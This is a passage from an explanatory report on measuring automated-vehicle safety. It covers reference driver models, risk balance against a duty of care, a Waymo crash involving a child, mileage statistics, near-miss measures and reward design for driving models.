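| Usual timing against the real driver | Later in 27 of 34 | Earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The "competent and careful" model crashed in three cases where ordinary drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car was moving sideways fast. The model takes the same time to respond however sudden the movement is, whereas people respond faster when a situation is urgent. NIEON addresses this problem with a variable response time.

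The Fuzzy Safety Model errs in the other direction, by braking too readily. It braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver in five events, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary motorway driving, it also braked for neighbouring vehicles that never left their lanes.

If a regulator uses a model of a human driver to decide which crashes were preventable, a model that reacts too slowly can let a system pass despite crashes that attentive people would avoid. A model that is too cautious can make a system fail for crashes that no real person could have prevented, because the model had already slowed down for an ordinary wobble by another vehicle.

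The sample was small, and Olleja and colleagues chose it in ways that affect the comparison. They left out events in which the volunteer was distracted or steered away, and two-thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35. They think their sample was, if anything, closer to average drivers than to careful ones, which would make the slow model look even worse. However, they counted a volunteer as responding once the car decelerated at only 0.2 m/s², which a driver can reach by lifting off the accelerator. So some of the half-second gap may be the difference between easing off and braking, although that would not explain the three crashes.

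The study covers only cut-ins, so it provides little evidence about how the same models handle other conflicts. But it shows that a regulator can require "competent and careful" driving and define it with a model that is neither competent nor careful. Olleja and colleagues recommend testing such models on both near-crashes and crashes, and checking when they brake as well as whether they collide.

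### Fewer injuries overall, or reasonable driving in each crash?

People disagree about whether to judge a fleet as a whole or one crash at a time, and even a perfect model of a careful driver would not settle this.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government concluded that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now usually call it positive risk balance. On this view, some crashes that technology cannot yet prevent are acceptable if the total falls. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) finds a similar requirement in an international technical report on automated driving, which suggests showing a positive balance before launch. But the survey notes that it is hard to prove a system has met such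 a target in each set of operating conditions. Regulators adopted reference drivers partly for that reason.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, think a favourable total is not enough. They propose treating the computer driver as if it owed other people the same duty of care as a human driver. After a crash, the manufacturer would be liable if a court found that a reasonable driver would have avoided the harm in that situation, whatever the fleet's record. A person who runs a red light and hits somebody cannot escape liability by pointing to twenty years of safe driving, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a company more leniently.

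Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people on a city's streets in a year, and a robotaxi fleet driving the same miles injures 40, ten of them in situations that any reasonable driver would have handled safely. The fleet has a clearly positive risk balance, but it drove worse than a reasonable driver in those ten cases.

A defender of totals can reply that the reasonable-driver test covers only the 40 and leaves out the 60 or more people who were not hurt, since they have no case files. If officials kept the fleet off the road because of the ten bad crashes, more people would be injured, and only a comparison of totals can show this.

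The reply is a sound objection to using the reasonable-driver test to ban a fleet, but Koopman and Widen's proposal is mainly about who pays for the harm. The city could keep the fleet, make the company pay compensation for the ten crashes and require it to fix whatever went wrong. Examining those crashes also provides information that the total doesn't show, since they are probably the ones a company could most easily have prevented.

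The reasonable-driver test excuses a company whose car drives as well as a reasonable human, even if the car failed to use sensors that could have detected a hazard earlier than any person could. The test sets a minimum for conduct, and that minimum is low for a car that can sense in every direction at once.

Britain's Act requires both kinds of evidence. Its careful-and-competent clause concerns how well the vehicles drive, and its road-safety clause is close to requiring a positive risk balance. The draft principles add that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any one group of road users. An overall improvement in safety could conceal such an increase.

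### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator hit a child in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* found from federal records that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

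Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A crash at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the figures are right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the child a worse injury. The Robot Report points out that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

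By rough arithmetic, Waymo's whole advantage over the modelled human in this comparison comes from braking about 0.3 seconds sooner. This assumes that both start at 17 mph and brake at a constant 7.6 m/s². Slowing to 6 mph then takes about 3.3 metres, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.1-metre difference in a little under 0.3 seconds. If the modelled human had reacted 0.1 seconds faster, the impact would have been at about 12 mph instead of 14.

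A driver can also be careful by approaching more slowly, and the same arithmetic can estimate the effect. If the car had approached at just under 16 mph and begun braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the child. The human, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from a little under 10 mph. Both estimates are slightly low, because a slower car also covers less distance before it starts braking. They also assume that the child appears at the same distance and ends up in the same place, which a real child may not do. Still, the car might have avoided the contact by driving 1 or 2 mph slower.

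Waymo's comparison appears to start both drivers at the same speed, so it cannot show whether that speed was right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The agency planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

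An average driver might have done worse than the Waymo, since many people drive past schools at more than 17 mph while distracted. The crash also barely affects Waymo's total, an implied figure of roughly 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. But a careful driver who saw a crossing guard, children and a row of double-parked cars might well have slowed to a crawl before any child ran out. At that speed, a driver with ordinary reflexes would have stopped in time and avoided a crash that Waymo's attentive reference driver could not.

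## What can be measured before enough crashes have happened?

A company with a new driving system has no crash record to compare with that of human drivers. The rarer the harm, the longer it takes to build one. A large fleet can show within months that it injures fewer people than human drivers do, but deaths are so rare that even Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are too few to show whether its cars kill fewer people. Developers and regulators therefore also use substitutes, such as near misses and simulated crashes, which are easier to collect than real crashes but harder to interpret.

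### The rule of three

A fleet that has driven *n* miles without a death may still have a true death rate above zero. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). That chance falls to 5 percent when λ*n* = ln 20, or about 3. Any rate higher than 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one death more than 95 percent of the time. This makes 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

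Kalra and Paddock (2016) used an equivalent formula in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* to calculate how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives *n* = 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes 3.9 million miles.

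A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail the zero-deaths test, because it has only about a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A single death raises the distance it needs to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate close to the human one to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80 percent chance of detecting that a fleet is 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles.

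Fleets that are much safer than human drivers need fewer miles to show it, but the formula behind the 11 billion figure is unreliable for them. It assumes that the number of deaths follows a bell curve, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate for low crash counts. For a fleet 80 percent safer than human drivers, the formula gives about 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation, using the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, gives about 580 million.

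### What 271 million miles can settle

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. They had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, according to Waymo's benchmark. Accounting only for chance, the reduction is between roughly 80 and 85 percent. Uncertainty about the benchmark, such as how many human crashes go unreported, now matters more than chance.

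Waymo's driving record is too short to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. If Waymo had none over that distance, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The bound would be 1.75 with one death and 2.3 with two.

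Waymo's headline figures combine crashes that caused deaths with those that caused serious injuries. Its cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but most of those 58 crashes would not have killed anyone, so the comparison provides little evidence about deaths alone.

Whether a fleet passes the test on deaths also depends on the benchmark. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was about 1.2 in 2024. At 1.2, a fleet needs only 250 million miles without a death to pass, so 271 million would be enough. But the national rate includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways. The rate for cars on city streets could be quite different, and if it is lower, a fleet would need more miles to pass.

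*AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that researchers stop the trial early. The injury data supports that comparison much better than the death data does. The article also quotes a critic who thinks regulators would halt a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries as automated driving has had. But a count of deaths can't support that conclusion either without the number human drivers would have caused over the same miles.

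### What a software update does to the evidence

These calculations treat the fleet as a single driver that never changes. Simpson points out that conventional vehicle approval assesses a vehicle when it enters service, whereas automated cars keep changing through updates. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version are evidence only about that version.

Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the first three months of the year, or about 17 million a month. If a new version ran for one month without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. It would have to run unchanged for 16 months at that pace without a death to pass Kalra and Paddock's test.

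Evidence about injury crashes builds up much faster. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes in 17 million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. If the new version had 11 over the same distance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction would start at about 70 percent.

Discarding all the older miles would waste useful data, because an update that changes little probably leaves the crash rate about the same. But deciding how much to count those miles means assuming that the new version is about as safe as the last one, which is what the evidence was supposed to show. An update could reduce ordinary crashes and still introduce a rare, serious fault. A fault that killed someone once every 50 million miles would by itself give the fleet nearly twice the human death rate, yet there would be about a 70 percent chance that it killed nobody in its first month.

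### Disengagements

Crashes are a lagging metric. Simpson classifies disengagements as a leading metric, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. A disengagement occurs when control passes from a test car's automated mode to the safety driver.

A disengagement count depends on the roads and on how nervous the safety driver is, and it also treats every takeover as equally serious. Suppose that over a million miles each, system A has 100 takeovers, two of which prevented a collision, and system B has 20, five of which did. B looks five times as good by disengagements, but without safety drivers it would have crashed two and a half times as often as A.

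Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse each takeover afterwards to assess what the car would have done if nobody had intervened. Counting only the takeovers that prevented a collision gives a much better measure than counting all of them, but it relies on simulating how other road users would have reacted.

One test that Simpson's organisation, TRL, applies to a metric is whether it encourages bad driving or is open to manipulation. Disengagements do badly on this test because a company could lower its count by telling safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in. The count also loses its meaning once a fleet goes driverless, because nobody is in the car to take over. TRL groups disengagements with other incomplete missions, including abandoned trips, system failures and "minimal risk manoeuvres", in which a car that can't continue brings itself to a safe stop. Companies can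 still count these other events without a safety driver.

### Time to collision and its blind spot

Surrogate safety measures record how close traffic came to a crash. The best known is time to collision (TTC). When one car is behind another in the same lane, TTC is the gap between them divided by the closing speed, the speed at which the gap is shrinking.

If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 20/10 = 2 seconds. Many systems for counting near misses would flag this. But if the driver brakes at once, the car can avoid contact with fairly gentle braking, a steady deceleration of 10²/(2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s².

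Suppose a car follows 3 metres behind another, with both travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph). The closing speed is zero, so the TTC is infinite and indicates no danger. But if the car in front brakes hard and the follower brakes equally hard after a delay, the follower travels an extra distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 15 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds uses up the 3-metre gap, and hardly any human could respond that fast.

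Other measures address some of these shortcomings. Time headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's own speed. For the tailgating car it is 0.2 seconds, which is short enough to show the danger. Post-encroachment time (PET) suits junctions and is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates a minimum safe distance from the vehicles' speeds and assumptions about how quickly they react and brake.

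The danger a measure indicates can also depend on the driver. Elayan and Kontar (2026) note in the literature review of *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* that TTC and PET were developed around human perception and reaction times, so a short TTC may not indicate danger for an automated car. In the first example, a human who takes one second to respond uses up 10 of the 20 metres and must then brake at 5 m/s². With the same TTC, an automated car that responds in 0.2 seconds needs to brake at only about 2.8 m/s².

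Someone also has to choose the threshold below which an event counts as a near miss. Simpson observes that there is no widely accepted definition of a near miss or objective method for classifying one. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers of near misses for identical driving.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

To stand in for crashes, near misses should have similar causes, and places or drivers with more near misses should also have more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested the second condition for roads. The researchers, most of them at Google, collected hard-braking events from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car phone system. They compared these with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia, controlling for road type, number of lanes, ramps and other features.

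Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates in both states, but the association was much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, a segment with ten times as much hard braking as an otherwise similar one would have about 70 percent more crashes per mile in Virginia, but only about 5 percent more in California. Both associations are statistically significant, but with so many segments, even a very weak association can be.

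Hard braking was still useful for finding some dangerous places. One short stretch near San Jose, where traffic merges between two busy freeways, had over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways and more than 80 crashes in ten years. The braking data came from a single recent month, so the study could detect only dangers that persist for years, such as a badly placed ramp.

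The study rates roads rather than drivers, which limits its use for automated cars. A junction with poor visibility makes everyone brake hard and crash more often. But the driver who brakes hardest there isn't necessarily the most dangerous, since hard braking is also how drivers avoid crashes.

Simulated traffic can include many crashes, so researchers can use it to test whether a measure picks out individual collisions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* with 1,656 four-second clips from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset. They scored each measure by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen collision as riskier than a randomly chosen clip without one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measure would score 1.

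| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| RSS | 0.53 |
| TTC, various versions | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| PET | 0.67 |
| FutureRisk, the researchers' own measure | 0.79 |

TTC ranked a collision as more dangerous than a harmless clip only about two times in three. RSS did barely better than guessing, but it correlated more strongly than any other measure with how hard road users braked or swerved in clips without a collision. A measure that detects alarming moments well can evidently still be poor at detecting crashes.

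FutureRisk's training also gives reason to doubt that near misses differ from crashes only in their outcome. Luo and colleagues trained it partly on the timing of collisions and sharp evasive manoeuvres. Without that part of the training, it became slightly better at identifying collisions (0.82) but much worse at ranking clips by the severity of evasive action. These results come from simulated crashes, and the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals.

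TTC does especially badly with pedestrians because it assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and course, and pedestrians can stop or turn almost instantly. A child walking along the pavement has an infinite TTC until the child steps into the road. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on DeepAccident to see which could identify the pedestrians that a car needed to notice. When TTC flagged a pedestrian, it was right 99 percent of the time, but it found only 3 percent of the pedestrians the car needed to notice. Another measure, time to accident, found 97 percent of them, but only 9 percent of its warnings were correct.

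The 3 percent figure is hard to interpret because there is no standard definition of which pedestrians matter. Gamerdinger and colleagues based their labels partly on TTC itself, which would make TTC's warnings look more accurate, and partly on everywhere a pedestrian could conceivably go, which would make TTC seem to miss more. But TTC's basic weakness follows from its formula.

A more direct test would compare several fleets or software versions to see whether those with fewer near misses later had fewer injury crashes. None of these studies does that. Outsiders would struggle to run such a test across companies because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Until someone runs it, a fall in near misses is a good reason to expect fewer crashes, but it can't establish how many fewer.

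### Replaying real crashes in simulation

Engineers can also replay real crashes with the automated system in place of one of the drivers and count the collisions and injuries avoided. Waymo did this with fatal crashes from the Phoenix area. Replays are useful for studying severe crashes because engineers can use crashes from years of human driving without waiting for the fleet to have any.

As a first check, the simulation should reproduce the original crash at about the right speed when it is run with the original driver's behavior. A stronger check is to compare predicted crash rates with the rates observed after release, which Waymo says it does. This comparison works best for common, minor crashes, and deaths are still too rare for it.

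The crash archive is also a biased sample. It contains situations that human drivers handled badly, but not those that humans handle easily and an automated system might mishandle, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes on some set of roads and a system avoids 75 of them in replay. If the system would also cause 30 crashes that no human would have had, its total is 55, which is a reduction of 45 percent rather than 75 percent.

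Another problem is that in the simplest replays, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the automated car does, as they did when Luo and colleagues compared four driving models. If the automated car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, though a real driver might have slowed down. Conversely, an automated car that swerves might avoid a crash only because nobody reacts to it. Engineers can simulate drivers who respond, but the result then depends on how realistically those drivers behave.

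### Simulating danger more often than it occurs

Simulation can also generate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose cars cut in dangerously ten times per million miles. A test fleet would have to drive a billion miles to encounter 10,000 dangerous cut-ins, whereas a simulator can skip the uneventful driving and run the cut-ins one after another.

If the system gets through all 10,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 crashes per 10,000 cut-ins. At ten cut-ins per million miles, that is 0.3 crashes of this kind per 100 million miles. This assumes the simulated cut-ins are realistic and varied, since running the same easy cut-in 10,000 times would provide almost no evidence about the hard ones.

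To estimate a crash rate across many kinds of situation, engineers must undo the oversampling. If situation *i* occurs *fᵢ* times per million miles and the system crashes in a share *cᵢ* of its simulated runs, the estimated rate is the sum of *fᵢcᵢ*. Without the frequencies, the better-scoring version can be the more dangerous one, as in this invented example:

| | Times per million miles | Version A crashes | Version B crashes |
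|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 10 | 0.2% of runs | 1.2% of runs |
| Pedestrian steps out | 1 | 5% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Both, in equal numbers | | 2.6% of runs | 2.1% of runs |
| Estimated crashes per million miles | | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Version B crashes in fewer simulated runs but would crash about twice as often on the road, because it is worse at the common situation.

Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) used large language models to generate 300,000 driving scenarios for *AgentDrive*, varying features such as the road layout, the weather, the traffic and other drivers' behaviour. A simulator runs each one, records measures such as the lowest TTC and the distance to the car ahead, and applies fixed rules to label the outcome as, for example, a safe stop or unsafe driving. A collection like this can expose weaknesses that ordinary test driving would take years to reveal. Estimating a crash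 rate from the share of scenarios a system passes would also require knowing how often each kind occurs in real traffic.

Those frequencies are hard to obtain for the rarest situations, which are often the ones that matter most. If a fatal combination of events is twice as common as engineers assume, their estimate of deaths from it should be twice as high. Engineers can check the simulator against common events, such as by comparing its rate of hard braking or minor bumps with the fleet's. A good match makes the simulator more credible, but it doesn't show that the simulator is right about severe crashes, which may have different causes. A situation that nobody has thought to include adds nothing to the estimated rate, however often it occurs on the road.

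## What do imitation and reward functions teach a car to do?

Engineers can use near misses and simulated crashes to evaluate a trained driving model, but they need an objective to train it. In imitation learning, the objective measures how closely the model reproduces recorded human driving. In reinforcement learning, it adds up points for what happens when the model drives in simulation. A model can do well on either objective and still drive dangerously.

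### Copying recorded drives

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Engineers give the model the road layout and traffic that a human driver faced at some moment, and it predicts the car's path over the next few seconds. The loss, the number that training lowers, can be the average squared distance between the predicted path and the one the human took:

*L* = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂ₜ* − *pₜ*‖²

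Here *pₜ* is the recorded position at time step *t*, *p̂ₜ* is the predicted position, and *T* is the number of steps.

This formula does not represent other road users. Suppose a recorded driver passes 1 metre to the left of a cyclist. A predicted path 1 metre farther left, on empty road, has a loss of 1 square metre. A path 1 metre farther right would make the car hit the cyclist, but it has the same loss. A path 1.5 metres farther left is still harmless, but its loss is 2.25 square metres, so it scores worse than the collision.

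Some models instead give a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of what the human did. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used this version in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a Waymo study. This version has the same weakness, because it still measures only resemblance to the human's choice. The two versions are mathematically equivalent if the probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted path.

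The loss is also an average over all the recordings, so rare situations hardly affect it. If one recording in 100,000 contains an emergency and the model's path is 3 metres off, that mistake adds 0.00009 square metres to the average. Reducing the error in ordinary driving from 10 centimetres to 9.95 would lower the average by slightly more than correcting the path in the emergency.

### How small errors compound

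An error of a few centimetres is usually harmless, but it changes where the car is when the model makes its next prediction. At 15 m/s (34 mph), a car that points 1 degree off course drifts sideways by 26 centimetres every second. Human drivers correct such drift early, so recordings contain few examples of a car that is badly out of position, and a model in that position is likely to make a larger error next. Researchers call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the model's own driving creates *covariate shift*.

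Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations. If mistakes had no after-effects, it would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in ten seconds. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too, and the average rises to about 5. With an error rate of ε and *T* decisions, the average is ε*T* without after-effects and roughly ε*T*²/2 in the worst case, where driving twice as long produces about four times as many mistakes. Real models recover from many of their errors, so their averages should fall between these two values.

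Covariate shift doesn't show up while a model is being trained by behaviour cloning, because every prediction starts from where the human driver was, a setup called open-loop training. In closed-loop training, the model's own actions determine what it encounters next, so it has to deal with its earlier mistakes. Some imitation methods do this by letting the model drive in a simulator and training it to get into the same situations as human drivers and act as they did. Lu and colleagues note that this can in principle solve the covariate shift problem. But these methods still give the model no explicit information that a collision is worse than a harmless detour.

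### Points for progress, comfort and safety

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded path. The model drives in a simulator, which awards or deducts points at each time step. A simple reward function might be:

reward = metres of progress − 0.5 × (harsh braking or swerving) − 1,000 × (collision)

The last two terms count only when the event happens. Training makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones because the algorithm multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ*ᵗ*, with γ just below 1. Since the model can crash in simulation without hurting anyone, it can learn from dangerous positions that no recording of human driving contains.

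The behavior a car learns from a reward function depends heavily on the weights. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) discusses a car that meets a stationary obstacle blocking its path. A person would wait, but if the reward function deducts 1 point for each second at a standstill and 100 points for a collision, the car scores better by hitting the obstacle than by waiting more than 100 seconds.

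### Reward functions before 2021

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 research papers in 2021, looking for flaws of this kind. Thirteen of the papers clearly rewarded driving habits such as steering straight, overtaking and not changing lanes, besides lane-keeping. By Goodhart's law, these habits can backfire when they become targets. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

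Knox and colleagues then studied ten of the papers more closely, and nine gave enough information to calculate the score of a whole trip. They compared staying parked with driving well until a crash halfway through the trip. Anyone would choose to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can happen when the points for completing half the trip outweigh the collision penalty.

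They also calculated how often a car could crash before its average score fell to that of a parked car, a break-even rate they call the indifference point. Let a successful trip be worth *S* points, a trip that ends in a crash −*C*, and staying parked 0. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, driving breaks even when *pS* = (1 − *p*)*C*. The car then completes *p*/(1 − *p*) = *C*/*S* successful trips for each crash. A successful trip covers the full distance *d*, and a trip that ends in a crash covers half of it, so the break-even distance per crash is (*C*/*S* + 0.5)*d*.

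If success is worth 100, a crash −900 and the trip is 10 km long, a car breaks even at one crash every (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km, counting the crashed trip as half completed. A car that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in ten therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. For the car to break even at one crash per 500,000 km, the penalty must rise to about 5 million, or about 50 million if trips worth 100 points are only 1 km long. A crash penalty is therefore hard to interpret without the trip length and the rest of the reward function.

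Under all nine reward functions, a car could crash more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score better than if it stayed parked. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37, a published estimate of the extra risk from alcohol. Even under the strictest function, driving scored better than staying parked until the crash rate reached 2,000 times the drunk teenager's. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by road standards. The others come from research papers dated 2017 to 2020, so they are not evidence about the rewards in today's commercial systems.

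The way researchers chose their rewards may explain some of these results. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can catch obvious failures, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one set of tests, and nobody knows how well it will work with others.

### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

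Early in training, a model crashes all the time. If the penalty for each crash is 5 million points, the model may soon learn to stay parked, and then it gets no practice at driving. Researchers arguably need small penalties to prevent this.

Knox and colleagues reply that developers can change the training method while keeping the same objective. Developers can start with a model that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the model improves. In their view, the reward function should describe what people want from the finished car, regardless of how well the car drives today, and a car that really does crash every 95 km should stay parked.

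Even a correct crash penalty can be hard to learn from. If a car crashes once per 500,000 km and each trip is 10 km, it crashes on about one trip in 50,000. A batch of 10,000 simulated trips then has about an 82 percent chance of containing no crash, in which case the model learns nothing from the penalty. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. Developers therefore also need to simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving, or to penalize risky driving before it leads to a crash.

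### What has changed in reward design

The review by Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found that some researchers now increase the penalty for a collision with impact speed, or with the vulnerability of whoever the car hits. Others deduct points when the time to collision gets short. But many still use one flat penalty, so a scrape at walking pace counts the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and several leave out comfort.

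Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried to fix these problems in *Balancing Progress and Safety* by ranking the goals of driving and giving the more important ones more weight. Their collision penalty rises with impact speed, up to twice its minimum. A separate risk term deducts points when the car gets closer to other vehicles than the safe distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. There is no penalty for running out of time, so the car can wait as long as it needs to. The researchers warn that a car may learn to stay still if progress gets the lowest weight. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, their reward reduced collision rates by 21 percent on average compared with other reward functions.

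Their design still does badly on Knox and colleagues' test. It awards up to 1 point for reaching the destination and deducts between 0.5 and 1 for a crash, then multiplies both by the same weight. If only these end-of-trip points count, a car could crash at top speed on half its trips, reach its destination on the rest, and score the same as a parked car. Including deductions for risk would make the function stricter, while including points for progress would make it more lenient.

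The test shows which bad drivers a reward function ranks above a parked car, but it doesn't predict how a well-trained car will drive. If a car can avoid a crash while losing almost no progress, even a small penalty is enough to teach it to do so.

The size of the crash penalty matters more when caution loses a little progress on every trip and prevents a crash on very few. For example, suppose slowing down past a school loses a car 1 point of progress and prevents one crash in every 100,000 passes. With a crash penalty of 900, slowing down avoids an average of 0.009 penalty points per pass, so the car would learn to keep up its speed. With a penalty of 5 million, it avoids an average of 50 points, so the car would learn to slow down.

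### Imitation with and without reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues tested whether a simple reward could make up for the weaknesses of imitation. They had recordings of more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, which they cut into ten-second segments. Their combined method maximises

E[Σ γ*ᵗrₜ*] + λ E[log π(*a*|*s*)]

The first term is the expected total reward. The second is the log of the probability that the model π gives to the human's action *a* in situation *s*, averaged over the recordings. λ sets how much imitation counts. The reward only deducts points when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The model has to learn everything else, including traffic rules, by imitation. It learns from both terms in familiar situations, but the reward has more influence in situations with few recordings.

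Lu and colleagues used a separate model to rate how likely each segment was to produce a collision or near miss. They trained four kinds of driving model on the hardest 10 percent of segments and tested them in simulation. A model failed a segment if it hit something or left the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
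|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 percent less often than closed-loop imitation. In one segment, a pedestrian emerged from a double-parked car. The imitation model hit the pedestrian, while the combined model left enough room. On the full test set, closed-loop imitation did slightly better, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning alone did worst on the full set. Its cars swerved and accelerated abruptly, and one was hit from behind after slowing down in a junction.

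The combined model also covered less distance than the imitation models, which could explain some of its safety. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress got the car much farther without a major loss of safety, but that a large one made results worse.

As in the simplest crash replays, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 failures from each model by cause. Another road user ran into the car after it departed from the human's path in 15 of the combined model's failures, but in only 6 of those for closed-loop imitation. The simulation may therefore understate the combined model's performance.

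None of these models was close to ready for the road, since a failure rate of 2.81 percent per ten-second segment is about one failure every six minutes. The study is good evidence that adding a reward helps most in dangerous situations, but it's from 2022, so we can't infer from it how large the benefit is for current systems.

### Learning to drive without human examples

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) went further and used no human driving data. They trained a model through self-play, in which it learns by interacting with copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, built at Apple, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One neural network controls all the road users and learns from their experience. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics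 processors.

Each road user gets its own randomly chosen reward weights, because training among identical drivers would prepare a car poorly for real traffic. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Up to 5 percent sometimes fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. Useful events are rare, so the training algorithm discards about 80 percent of the simulated experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

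A car can still score higher by running a red light, because the reward function counts later points for less. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 per second and the car has 1 point to collect beyond the light. Waiting ten seconds reduces the value of that point by about 0.1, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.45. A penalty of 0.2 for running the light would keep the car from running short lights but not long ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, and report that the model also learned to handle much longer ones.

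A single model beat the best specialised system on each of three benchmarks, two of them based on recordings of real traffic. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The researchers reviewed all 187 and judged only five to be avoidable and the model's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle swerved into the model's car, or the scenario began with the car already touching something.

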